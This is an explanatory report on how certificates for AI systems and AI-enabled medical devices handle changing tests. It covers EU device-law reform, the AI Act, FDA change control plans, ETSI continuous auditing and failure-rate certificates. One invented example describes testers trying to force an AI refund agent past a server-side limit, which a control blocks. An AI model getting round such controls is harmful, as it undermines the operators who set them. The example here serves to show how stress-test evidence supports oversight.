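The periodic review would focus on whether the device matches the state of the art, the effect of any changes, and the results of monitoring. A new test could therefore still count against an unchanged device, but the certificate would not lapse if nobody carried out the review. For certificates on particular devices, the European Commission expects the review of the technical file to be about 60% as deep as it is now.

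A change plan would set the limits within which a manufacturer could modify its device without seeking approval again. It could cover some software changes and, for example, a longer shelf life if the manufacturer has a validated method for determining it.

The six savings in the table add up to about €2 billion a year. Periodic review accounts for roughly a ninth of that, so the EU could keep the five-year limit and still save most of the money. More than half would come from ending the yearly reading of technical files, but that reading is also an outsider's most regular chance to notice that a device's evidence comes from an outdated test. Notified bodies would instead open a file because of incidents, monitoring data, significant changes, faults in the quality system or "other justified concerns". A new test that nobody has yet run on the device would fit only the last of these.

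The estimates are rough. The Commission based the largest on the assumption that 20% of today's file reviews would remain, and the one for change plans on the industry's view that the plans would cut costs by a third. The figures for unannounced audits are hard to reconcile, because the audits cost €200 million in total, apparently over five years, yet halving them is supposed to save €63 million a year. The Commission thinks most of its estimates are too low because they leave out manufacturers' internal costs. It does not estimate the cost of any additional defects that fewer checks might let through.

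The proposal would also set lighter requirements for "well-established technologies". To qualify, a device must have a simple and stable design, a good safety record and a long history on the EU market, and the state of the art in its field must have changed little. The UK government gives sutures and dental fillings as examples. Few AI systems could meet the last condition, which makes it a sensible way to decide which products need fewer checks.

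### The dispute over expiry dates

Manufacturers and others who want to end fixed re-certification argue that it repeats earlier work and overlaps with the yearly audits and the monitoring. An expiry date can also cause trouble in public tenders and in countries that require a valid EU certificate before they register a device. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) summarises the official evaluation of the present rules, which found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks, and delays before patients get new devices. Some doctors have similar complaints. The European Association of Nuclear Medicine strongly supports a robust system, but finds certification too complex, slow and expensive, particularly for software, and wants notified bodies to have more capacity (EANM, 2026).

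The notified bodies oppose the plan. The TÜV-Verband's *EU-Kommission gibt Vorsorgeprinzip auf* reports that they sent an open letter to members of the Parliament and to the governments in July 2026.

Joachim Bühler, managing director of the TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warns that safety defects would often be discovered only after someone became suspicious or a patient was harmed.

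These critics have money at stake. The €1.1 billion saving on technical files consists of fees that manufacturers now pay to notified bodies, and the association itself says the plan endangers the bodies' economic basis. Their argument still has force for a device whose test is out of date, because the device may cause no incident until a weakness the old test missed hurts a patient.

A review is also easier to put off when the certificate has no expiry date. If a certificate expires and the review is late, the manufacturer has to stop selling the device, even if nothing is wrong with it. If the certificate continues, the device stays on sale and patients bear the risk that it no longer meets current standards. A manufacturer that expects a bad result therefore has a strong reason to apply on time only if its certificate will expire.

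Expiry dates can be postponed, however, as the EU did when thousands of old certificates were about to expire at once. One compromise would be to set a deadline for each review but suspend the certificate only if the manufacturer had failed to submit its evidence. This would protect manufacturers from a notified body's delays without letting them benefit from their own.

Supervision according to risk also depends on knowing where the risks are. RAPS's *Notified bodies call for access to Eudamed* reports that a trade group has asked the authorities to give notified bodies access to the EU's database on medical devices, so that they can do the job the proposal gives them. The request is reasonable, since the proposal would otherwise leave them with less information than they have now. Manufacturers and others report about 144,000 serious incidents with medical devices each year, and notified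 bodies would routinely assess only the most serious. But a database of incidents would not show them that a laboratory had published a harder test.

### Where the proposal stands

Parliament called for a revision of the device rules in October 2024, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, called for reforms that December. According to the centre-left S&D Group's *Medical device safety is non-negotiable*, the centre-right European People's Party wanted to abolish re-certification during the debate on Parliament's resolution, and the S&D Group opposed doing so without a proper assessment.

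Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December 2026. The health committee voted on 3 December, and the same day the TÜV-Verband's *EU-Gesundheitsausschuss lässt Chance für mehr Patientensicherheit ungenutzt* criticised the outcome as a missed chance for patient safety. The five-year limit applies until Parliament and the Council agree on a text and the EU adopts it, which the UK government expects in the second quarter of 2027.

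### Which law governs AI in medical devices

At present, a device that contains AI and needs a notified body generally falls under both EU medical device law and the AI Act, whose requirements are due to apply from August 2028.

The device proposal would change this by moving the two device regulations to section B of Annex I, which lists the laws on cars and aircraft. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to products in section B only through later rules under the product law. If the EU adopts the proposal on time in 2027, devices could leave the AI Act's main regime before its requirements apply to them.

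The argument for the move is that device law already requires risk management, technical documentation and monitoring, so manufacturers would otherwise do some of the work twice. The TÜV-Verband insists that the AI Act must cover medical devices too, and it warned against exemptions again in its statement on the committee vote. For retesting, the main loss would be a precise legal basis. If a device did poorly on a new robustness test, the notified body could no longer cite an article on robustness and would have to argue from the general balance of benefits and risks.

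The proposal would also put some software into lower risk classes. Software that dropped to class I would normally need no notified body, so the AI Act would not treat it as high-risk under Annex I, whichever section of the annex listed the device laws.

The AI Act limits certificates for Annex I systems to five years. If Parliament and the Council abolished the expiry date in device law but left devices where they are in Annex I, it would be unclear whether the AI Act's limit applied to a certificate issued under device law. Unless the legislators settled this in the text, manufacturers might face an expiry date under one law that the other had abolished.

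### The example system as a medical device

Suppose, for illustration, that the face-identification system counts as a class IIb device because hospitals use it to match patients with their medicines. A notified body certifies it in January 2028, and version 2 of the test suite appears in July 2029.

Under the present rules, the certificate expires in January 2033 at the latest. The notified body might ask about version 2 at one of its yearly audits. If it does not, the manufacturer has to report the change in test methods when it applies for renewal, by which time version 4 may be out. The body would then judge whether the missed manipulations are an acceptable risk, and the 95% pass mark would not be decisive. The system's 88% on version 2 is slightly better than the reference panel's average of 86%, which counts in its favour. If several competitors detected 95%, 88% would be much harder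 to defend.

Under the proposal, the certificate has no end date. If the manufacturer has a good record, the notified body audits it every two years and opens the technical file only when there is a reason to. The notified body might first consider version 2 at a periodic review, which it schedules according to how risky it thinks the device is. To avoid a long wait, it could limit the certificate to three years from the start, on the grounds that tests of this kind change quickly. If the manufacturer had agreed a suitable change plan, the manufacturer could retrain the system on the new manipulations and supply the improved version without waiting for another approval.

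## The US Food and Drug Administration: approving future changes in advance

Manufacturers of medical devices in the US can already agree a plan for future changes with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This predetermined change control plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will test each one, and the FDA reviews it together with the device. The plan covers a product that changes while its tests stay largely the same. A certification body could adapt the idea for the opposite case, in which the tests change after it has issued a certificate.

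### Why learning devices need a plan

A manufacturer generally has to send the FDA a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule is reasonable for a device whose design changes every few years, but software that learns from patient data may be ready for an update every few months, and each significant update would need its own submission. Like the EU's fees for reviewing changes, this gives manufacturers a reason to combine or postpone updates.

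The FDA proposed change plans in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a change needs no new submission if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved and the device keeps its intended use. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes and require the manufacturer to notify the agency or users if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

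The FDA's final guidance of December 2024, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, gives the details for AI devices. The agency reissued it on 18 August 2025, according to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025). A summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), shows that the new version has the same three-part plan and the same six groups of examples.

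The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer has to follow its own plan once the FDA has authorised it. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seek to have it seized or to stop its sale.

### The three parts of a plan

The **description of modifications** lists the planned changes. The FDA wants a limited number, each specific enough to test. A manufacturer might plan to retrain its model to make it more accurate, accept images from additional cameras, or improve results for a group of patients it had too little data on. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will install the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

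The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers where new data will come from, how experts will establish the right answer for each case, and how the manufacturer will keep test data away from its developers.
- The retraining component identifies which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a shift in the data the device receives.
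- Performance evaluation covers the measurements, the statistical tests and the criteria an update has to meet.
- Update procedures cover how the manufacturer will install an update, tell users about it, monitor the results and, where applicable, return to an earlier version.

The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first alone and then in combination with the others. For example, a model retrained to raise fewer alarms might be safe with the current sensors but miss too many real problems with a new sensor that gives a weaker signal.

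If the FDA and the manufacturer cannot agree on a plan, the FDA may still authorise the device without one. Changing an authorised plan generally requires a new submission. The FDA intends to focus on what is new and does not plan to re-review updates the manufacturer has already made under the old plan.

### A patient monitor, and a change outside its plan

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The retrained model's sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, may fall below the original device's by no more than an agreed margin.

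The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original device detects 90% of episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points. The whole confidence interval for the difference between the retrained model and the original must lie above −3, because the retrained model could score 87% or more by luck. If it scores 89% and the interval runs from −2.5 to +0.5, the update passes. A smaller study might give the same 89% with an interval from −4 to +2, and the update would fail.

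In the FDA's first scenario, false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, records the change and releases the new version without a submission.

In the second scenario, retraining changes neither rate, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins and wants to advertise this. The plan covers neither the new claim nor a method of testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission. This must include a proposed plan for the modified device and should summarise any updates made under the old plan. The manufacturer cannot sell the device with the new claim until the FDA authorises it, though the existing version can presumably stay on sale.

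A manufacturer that cannot resolve an update's test failure must record the result and keep the update off the market. It may test again if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the FDA added this exception to the final guidance. A corrupted file would be a fair reason to retest, but a manufacturer that interpreted the exception broadly could keep testing until an update passed.

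### What happens to the test data

The FDA wants test data to be independent of the training data and generally to come from different hospitals or clinics. It also recommends "sequestering" the test data, which means that the model's developers have no access to them.

Even hidden data become less reliable with repeated use, because developers learn something from every result. Repeated testing also gives a provider more chances to pass by luck. In the invented face-identification test, a system that detects 94% of all manipulated images has just under a one-in-four chance of reaching the 95% pass mark. If a provider tested five equally good versions and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be nearly three in four. The real chance would be lower because versions of the same system tend to miss the same images, but the provider could still release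 the luckiest version instead of the best one. The FDA asks manufacturers that plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this kind of bias, but does not prescribe a method or a maximum number of uses.

Test data also become outdated. The FDA asks how a manufacturer will add to or replace older cases so that the test reflects current patients and medical practice, and what criteria it will use to remove obsolete data. So the items in a test may change under a plan, provided the manufacturer explains in advance how it will choose them.

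The acceptance criteria are more stable. The manufacturer sets them before it makes the change, and compares each new version with both the previous version and the original device. The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. If each update could be 3 points worse than the one before, the tenth could be 30 points worse than the original. Requiring every version to stay within 3 points of the original limits the total loss to 3 points, apart from statistical error. When the test data change, the manufacturer can run the original device on the new data too, as long as it has kept a working copy.

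The FDA is less flexible about how experts determine the right answer for each case, known as the reference standard. In another of its examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, a change the FDA had already agreed to in the plan. But the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. A plan can allow new test cases, but it generally doesn't cover an update that requires a different way of judging them.

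### Who uses the plans, and what the updates have done

Early users of these plans included Apple, for a feature that notifies people of an irregular heart rhythm, and Beacon Biosignals, for software that identifies sleep stages. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reported that the FDA's public databases included roughly three dozen authorised devices with plans.

Most AI devices still have no predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) studied 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The number is growing in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reviewed FDA data up to April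 2026 and found 170 devices of all kinds with plans. Of these, 34 were radiology AI devices, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025 alone.

Outsiders can see only part of these plans. Dabek and colleagues found a list of permitted changes for 90% of the plans and an impact assessment for 72%. Public documentation averaged 5 on the radiology review's eight-point scale. For 9 of the 34 devices, the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary. The public summaries did not describe continuous monitoring or the level of drift that would lead to retraining. A hospital can therefore usually find out what the manufacturer may change, but not how bad the results must get before the manufacturer has to act.

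There is little public evidence on how devices perform after such updates. One detailed case is Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The original version used only the scan. Under its plan, the manufacturer added a second model that also takes account of the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, some of whom work for the manufacturer, ran both versions on the same 300 patients:

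| Result | Original | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease whom it ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The update was well within the plan's margin of 10 points. The confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the update was right about eight of them. Ten disagreements are too few to show that the update is better, but the study does show that it is unlikely to be much worse on patients like these.

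Because both versions are tested on the same patients, any difference in the results comes from the software. But the hospitals collected these cases between 2005 and 2018, so the comparison does not measure how well either version works with the newest scanners or today's patients.

In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) propose running two checks side by side. Each retrained model takes a fixed test, while a separate monitor looks for changes in incoming patient data and checks the model already in use. In one experiment with a model that predicts sepsis, they added data from 100 patients with severely distorted values. The retrained model still passed the fixed test, but the model already in use failed on the new data and the monitor raised an alarm.

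That distortion was artificial, but the researchers also tried their method for detecting changes on real data from a second hospital. The method gave no false alarms at its lower threshold and recognised the difference every time when it had data from at least 500 patients. It cannot detect a change in how the same measurements relate to illness, so it would not replace new tests.

### Criticisms of the FDA's approach

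According to Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, plans cover only changes that a manufacturer can describe when it applies, which manufacturers of innovative AI devices often cannot do. They add that, in US experience, how flexible a plan is depends on what the regulator will accept. The FDA could answer that it must be able to judge a change before agreeing to it, and that manufacturers can still use the ordinary route for all other changes. This is a good defence of narrow plans, but it also means that they will not help much with systems that learn continuously in ways nobody has specified.

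Afdideh and colleagues object that the FDA lets manufacturers choose the metrics, the thresholds and the signs of drift that should trigger an update. They also point out that a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable adverse event, so it will not show up in the FDA's incident database. A single threshold would make little sense for both a sleep monitor and a ventilator, and the FDA does review each manufacturer's proposed criteria. But if those criteria stay confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the FDA holds similar devices to similar standards.

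It is not clear why so few manufacturers use the plans. *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that lawyers at a conference in May 2025 warned companies not to underestimate how long a plan takes to write. Manufacturers can use the Special 510(k), an FDA submission type for changes to existing devices, to revise a plan but not to add a first one, which Baumhardt regrets. Dabek and colleagues found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, and concluded that there must be other barriers not yet identified.

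Another weakness is that the manufacturer tests its own updates and decides whether they pass. The FDA has approved the method in advance, and the manufacturer must keep records under its quality system. These safeguards make cheating risky, but an honest mistake in the analysis could let a faulty update reach patients before anyone outside the company checked the analysis.

### A plan for changes to the test

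The FDA already allows something similar for antimicrobial susceptibility tests, which laboratories use to find out which drugs will work against an infection. The test measures how much of a drug it takes to stop the bacteria growing, and a "breakpoint" is the cutoff for classifying the bacteria as susceptible or resistant. Under guidance from 2023, manufacturers can use a change plan to adopt revised breakpoints, according to FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024). These revisions change only how the measurement is interpreted. The comparison with AI certificates is loose because a breakpoint classifies bacteria and does not determine whether the device is good enough to sell.

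The FDA's guidance on AI devices does not cover plans for changing a test suite, but its structure suggests what one could contain:

| Part of the plan | For a changing product (FDA) | For a changing test (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining, new sources of data, better results for a group of patients | Replacing leaked or faulty items, adding new ones within set limits |
| Comparison study | Original and updated products take the same test | Certified products and a panel of reference systems take both versions of the test |
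| Criterion | Acceptance criteria fixed in advance | A rule fixed in advance for converting the pass mark |
| Changes beyond the limits | New submission | New assessment |

The conversion rule would depend on the kind of revision. Score equating would be enough for new items that resemble the old ones, but items that represent a new threat would need a separate minimum score.

The limits could be numerical, such as a maximum share of items replaced or a maximum fall in the reference panel's average score. Whoever writes the plan could then set them without knowing what the next attack will look like, which partly answers Freyer and colleagues' objection. But these numbers would not measure how dangerous an attack is. A new method might account for only five items and still be the one that criminals are using. The certification body would therefore need the power to order an early re-assessment,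 which would give providers somewhat less certainty.

A failure would also have different consequences. An update that fails under an FDA plan normally leaves the manufacturer free to keep selling the existing version, but when a certified product fails a new test, the failing version is already on sale. A plan for new tests would have to specify whether the certificate ends, continues for a fixed repair period or continues with a notice to buyers.

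The organisation that maintains the test suite should probably write the plan, and the certification body should approve it. If each provider negotiated its own plan, as manufacturers do with the FDA, two certificates for the same test could soon mean different things. Providers would accept the common plan when they applied, so they would know how much the test could change.

A provider might combine this with a plan for retraining its product. If the product and the test changed at once, nobody could tell which had caused a change in the score. The laboratory should therefore run the old product on the new test before it examines the retrained one.

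### The example system with a plan for test changes

Suppose the face-identification system's certificate of January 2028 includes such a plan. If a new version of the test suite replaces no more than a quarter of the images and lowers the reference panel's average by no more than 5 points, linear equating sets the new pass mark. Any larger revision requires a re-assessment within twelve months, and the certificate stays valid in the meantime. Version 2 exceeds both limits, because it replaces 40% of the images and lowers the panel's average from 94% to 86%. The provider therefore has until July 2030 to have the system re-assessed, and the laboratory has to decide whether detecting 119 of the 160 new images is enough.

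If the suite's maintainers had introduced the same 160 images in two equal steps, each step could have stayed within the limits. The system would have detected about 370 images after the first step, against a converted pass mark of 366 (if the panel's standard deviation was then 4 points), and about 352 after the second, against a pass mark of 351. It would therefore have kept its certificate without a re-assessment. To prevent this, the plan would have to require that every revision be compared with version 1, as the FDA has manufacturers compare every update with the original device.

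## Proposals for continuous assessment and for certificates that state a rate

Even with an agreed plan for new tests, a year or more may pass between assessments of a system. Several recent proposals would check AI systems far more often, or would require each certificate to state how often the system fails and how long that figure remains valid. These proposals have mostly not been put into practice yet.

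### One cycle of continuous auditing

The most official proposal is ETSI's specification TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). ETSI, CEN and CENELEC are the three organisations that the EU recognises as writers of European standards. The specification describes how to check automatically and repeatedly whether an AI system still meets its requirements.

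Before the first check, the provider collects the requirements that apply to its system. For each one, it chooses a metric, a threshold, a measurement method and a frequency, so that software can measure it. These choices go into a machine-readable file that controls all later checks.

One of ETSI's invented examples is a model that predicts next week's sales for an online shop. The main risk is that shoppers change their habits and the model, trained on older sales, starts to predict badly. One cycle runs as follows:

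1. A trigger starts the cycle. The file schedules this check every day and whenever the provider installs a new model. Events such as a drop in performance or a security anomaly can also start a cycle.
2. Software gathers the evidence. It compares recent sales data with the training data and calculates the "population stability index", which rises as the two drift apart.
3. The software compares the result with the threshold in the file. The limit is 0.20, but the index has reached 0.27 and has been too high for three days.
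4. The system's status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)". The report gives the provider eight days to retrain the model on recent data, and later cycles show whether the repair worked.

This method can respond to changes in the world even when nobody has modified the product, which the AI Act's rule on substantial modification cannot do. But the index only measures how much the data have changed, and the forecasts might stay accurate after a large change or become inaccurate after a small one.

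### Who may change the metrics

The provider defines the scope, chooses the metrics and thresholds, runs the software and reviews the results. In a self-assessment, it also records the system's status. In a third-party assessment, an outside body examines the results and, where applicable, checks or accepts the provider's choice of metrics.

For certification, an accredited body audits the reports and the evidence behind them. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which the body's software could automatically renew or revoke as new data arrive. The provider would be liable for the integrity of the data, and the certification body for applying the decision rules correctly.

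The metrics can change too. The provider has to run a procedure for reviewing and updating them, which ETSI expects to respond to new technology, risks and rules. Customers, regulators and others with an interest in the system approve the measurement file at the start, and again only after a significant change to the system, its data or the requirements.

A new test suite for an old requirement is none of these, so a provider could apparently replace a test with a newer or easier one without seeking approval again, although an outside auditor might object.

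The specification also sets no transition period during which results on the old metric still count, and it does not require the provider to run the old and new metrics side by side. An unchanged system could therefore lose its status the day after the provider adopts a harder test.

### Legal standing and trials

A technical specification gives no presumption of conformity by itself. ETSI expects future harmonised standards to require continuous assessment, though it acknowledges that the AI Act does not. In announcing the specification in January, ETSI (2026) stressed that the method supports post-market monitoring. That is probably its most realistic use for now, since providers have to collect monitoring data anyway.

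There is little evidence yet on how well the method works. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) introduced it in a proof of concept and tested it on a system that answers questions about medical images. They applied their chosen guidelines only in part. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, describes its own key role in the group behind the specification in *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*. A trial in which a certification body suspended a real product's certificate and later restored it would provide much more evidence.

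ETSI's working group on AI testing also wants to use AI to automate conformance testing, including writing the test specifications. If that works, new tests will appear even faster, and a transition rule will matter more.

### A certificate that states a failure rate

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes replacing the yes-or-no certificate with a claim about how often a system fails in use. The claim has these main parts:

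| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Configuration digest | A digital fingerprint of the exact model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits |
| Declared mixture | The kinds of task the system will face, and the share of each |
| Failure threshold (τ) | The failure rate that the system must stay below |
| Certification level (α) | The highest acceptable chance of certifying a system that fails too often |
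| Monitoring level (β) | The highest acceptable chance of a false alarm while the system is in use |
| Horizon (H) | The number of tasks after which the claim expires |
| Fallback | What takes over if the claim ends, such as a human check |

To certify a system, the assessor runs it on n fresh tasks and counts the failures, k. The assessor then calculates an upper bound on the system's true failure rate:

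U(k, n) = Beta⁻¹(1 − α; k + 1, n − k)

Beta⁻¹ is the inverse of the beta distribution, a function that statistical software provides. A system with a true failure rate of U would have only an α chance of failing k times or fewer. The assessor certifies the system if U is no higher than the threshold.

With a threshold of 5%, a certification level of 2.5% and 400 tasks, 11 failures give an upper bound of about 4.9%, and 12 give about 5.2%. The limit is therefore 11. The invented face-identification system missed 12 images on version 1, so it would fail by one image, although it beat the 95% pass mark by eight. The pass mark concerns only those 400 images, while the upper bound allows for the possibility that the system was lucky. (The interval calculated earlier for this system just cleared 95%, but it came from an approximation that is slightly more generous.)

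A system with a true miss rate of 6% on manipulated images reaches the 95% pass mark a little under a quarter of the time, but would get a certificate under the stricter rule only 0.2% of the time. However, good systems would also often fail under this rule. One with a true miss rate of 3% would pass only 46% of the time. With 1,600 images, the limit rises to 62 misses and the same system would pass about 98% of the time. A provider with a good product can therefore make failing by bad luck less likely by paying for a larger test.

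Each audit in this design uses fresh tasks in the declared proportions, so there is no permanent test suite to go out of date, and new attacks enter the audit as they become common in use. A provider might declare an unrealistically easy mixture, so deVadoss would charge a penalty that grows with the gap between the declared mixture and the tasks the system really receives.

In a simulation of 500 invented deployments, systems that failed too often still obtained certificates 46% of the time when there was no penalty. A high enough penalty cut this to 0.2%. The penalty only works if somebody can observe the real tasks. deVadoss suggests that cloud platforms and app stores could do this, but leaves open who would supervise them.

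deVadoss objects that the AI Act's assessments have neither a stated confidence level nor an expiry date. The first point is right. The second is true only of self-assessment, because certificates from notified bodies do expire.

### Repeated attempts and the error budget

If a system loses its certificate whenever something changes, its provider will apply many times, and each attempt is a new chance to pass by luck. An error budget limits the total chance, across all attempts, of certifying a system that fails too often.

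The simplest way to keep within the budget is to halve the certification level each time. With a total budget of 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, so the sum never exceeds 5%. The limits below follow from the paper's formula, again for 400 tasks and a threshold of 5%:

| Attempt | Certification level | Failures allowed | Chance that a system with a 2% failure rate passes |
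|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 11 | 89% |
| 2nd | 1.25% | 10 | 82% |
| 5th | 0.16% | 7 | 45% |
| 10th | 0.005% | 4 | 10% |

By the tenth attempt, a good system has almost no chance of passing. A provider that updates its system every month would reach its tenth attempt within a year.

deVadoss therefore considers "alpha-investing", a method from statistics in which a provider starts with a stock of error budget, spends some on each attempt and earns some back with each certificate. This limits roughly the share of certificates that are wrong instead of the chance of ever issuing a wrong one. The third option is to give every attempt the same certification level, which deVadoss describes as the usual practice today.

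The paper compares the three rules over 24 simulated attempts. In 70% of them the system was good, with a 2% failure rate, and in the rest its failure rate was at the 5% limit.

| Rule | Good systems that passed | Sequences with at least one wrong certificate | Approximate share of certificates that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Same level each time | 94% | 23% | 1.6% |
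| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% | 2.7% |

In this simulation, the usual practice did better than alpha-investing in every column. But alpha-investing keeps the approximate share of wrong certificates below 5% even if most applicants are bad, which a constant level cannot guarantee. A regulator would need to know what kinds of system apply before choosing between the two methods. The simulations cannot provide that information, because all the paper's numerical evidence comes from invented systems.

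### Assumptions and evidence that can expire

Brecker and colleagues found that older research on assessing AI often assumed that neither the model nor its data would change afterwards, which is rarely realistic. Other methods allow for change but require a new assessment after each one. deVadoss's configuration digest is one of these methods. Even a small edit to a prompt produces a new digest and ends the claim, which is a much stricter rule than the AI Act's test for a substantial modification.

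*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a more selective approach, in which each certificate would list the assumptions it depends on and what would count as a material change. If an assumption failed, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until somebody had reviewed it. The timing of checks would also depend on how quickly things change. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Software would continuously monitor faster changes, such as those in user behaviour or a system's settings.

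A new test would lead to a review of such a certificate only if the result could violate one of the certificate's listed assumptions. If the list covered only the model version and safety settings, the discovery of a new attack would not start a review. The certifier could add an assumption that no published attack succeeds more than 5% of the time, so that a higher success rate on a new test would start one.

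*R-BED* applies the same idea to each piece of evidence. A register records which claim the evidence supports, the configuration tested, a date for review, an optional expiry date and the components on which the evidence depends. When a component changes, the effect depends on the size of the change and the importance of the component:

| Importance of the component to the evidence | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
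|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In the paper's invented example, an AI agent handles customer refunds, and a separate control on the company's server blocks refunds above a limit. Testers tried to force 60 such refunds through, and the control stopped them all. This evidence stays valid after a small correction to the agent's prompt, but not after a major change to the model. The permission to use the system then needs a review, because it is valid only as long as the evidence behind it.

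This could save a lot of retesting if the provider knows which components matter, which is easier to determine for a control on a server than for the inside of a neural network. Many of the experts Brecker and colleagues interviewed thought assessors often have to examine the whole system again after retraining. R-BED's table also does not account for the way small patches could add up to a major change.

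The table covers changes to the system, its data and its monitoring, but it has no row or column for a new attack or test suite. The provider can still name either one as a trigger for reassessment. Registering the test suite as a component would be a simple improvement. A new version with a few corrected items would then count as a patch, and one that adds a new class of attacks would count as a major change.

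| Proposal | What ends or weakens the certificate or claim | When a new test appears and the product is unchanged | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI | An automated result outside its threshold | Counts once the provider adds it to the metrics | A proof of concept |
| deVadoss | A changed configuration, an alarm or the end of the horizon | Counts once the new kinds of task appear in real use | Simulations |
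| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The failure of a stated assumption | Counts if it affects a listed assumption | Comparable rules in aviation and information security |
| *R-BED* | Expired evidence, or a change to something it depends on | Counts at the review date, or earlier if named as a trigger | One invented example |

### What automated checks miss

Software can only check what somebody has recorded, and some risks leave few traces in a log. ETSI's second example is an assistant that drafts replies to customers. At most 0.5% of its outputs and log entries may contain personal data, and the report shows 0.3%. But that figure includes only the leaks that the scanner recognised, so it omits any unusual name that the scanner missed. A better scanner could therefore raise the figure even if the assistant had not changed.

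As a safeguard, ETSI requires the provider to trace each metric to a risk and a requirement, and to document the uncertainty in each measurement. This makes irrelevant metrics easier to spot, but it cannot reveal a risk that nobody listed. R-BED treats a danger that nobody monitors as an unresolved question, never as evidence of safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* would still have people try to break a system in loosely structured ways, because this can find failures that standard tests miss.

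The experts Brecker and colleagues interviewed had similar doubts about the monitoring tools available in 2022, which covered only parts of a system and detected deviations only after they had occurred. The tools have probably improved since, but a monitor still can't detect a pattern until some failures have happened.

deVadoss's simulations show how long this can take. When a system's failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%, the monitor always raised an alarm, after 55 tasks on average. When the rate rose only to 8%, still well above the 5% threshold, it raised an alarm in just 45% of the runs, and those alarms took 490 tasks on average. In the other runs, the system kept its certificate through all 1,000 remaining tasks.

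### Buyers, contracts and changes of status

A hospital cannot easily replace its software whenever a certificate changes status. If its contract requires a valid certificate at all times, and the system is non-conformant for eight days while the provider retrains it, the hospital may have to switch the system off or breach its own rules. ETSI's specification does not set out what a temporary loss of status means in practice, whereas the EUCC has rules on suspension.

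The other proposals reduce the disruption differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns auditors against overreacting to small changes. Under R-BED, evidence that needs a retest can support a system's existing use until a deadline, but cannot justify expanding that use. This seems a good compromise for buyers, who could keep using the system while the provider repeats the test.

deVadoss would have the provider name a fallback from the start, and points out that the fallback has costs too. Suppose a deteriorating system fails in 20% of cases and human checkers fail in 1%. Switching to the checkers prevents 19 failures per 100 tasks. If checking 100 tasks costs more than those 19 failures would, switching does more harm than good. A regulator that counted only failures would still record the switch as an improvement.

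Frequent changes also make legal certainty harder, though a precise claim can help in court. deVadoss suggests that using a system beyond its stated horizon, or after an alarm, should count as a breach of a recorded duty. A court would then have a clear date from which the user should have stopped relying on the certificate.

### The cost for small providers

To use ETSI's method, a company needs monitoring infrastructure, experts in both AI and auditing, a training programme and a named owner for each system's risks. Much of this costs about the same whether the company has ten customers or ten thousand. Some of the experts Brecker and colleagues interviewed said monitoring tools were so expensive that certain uses of AI were no longer worthwhile.

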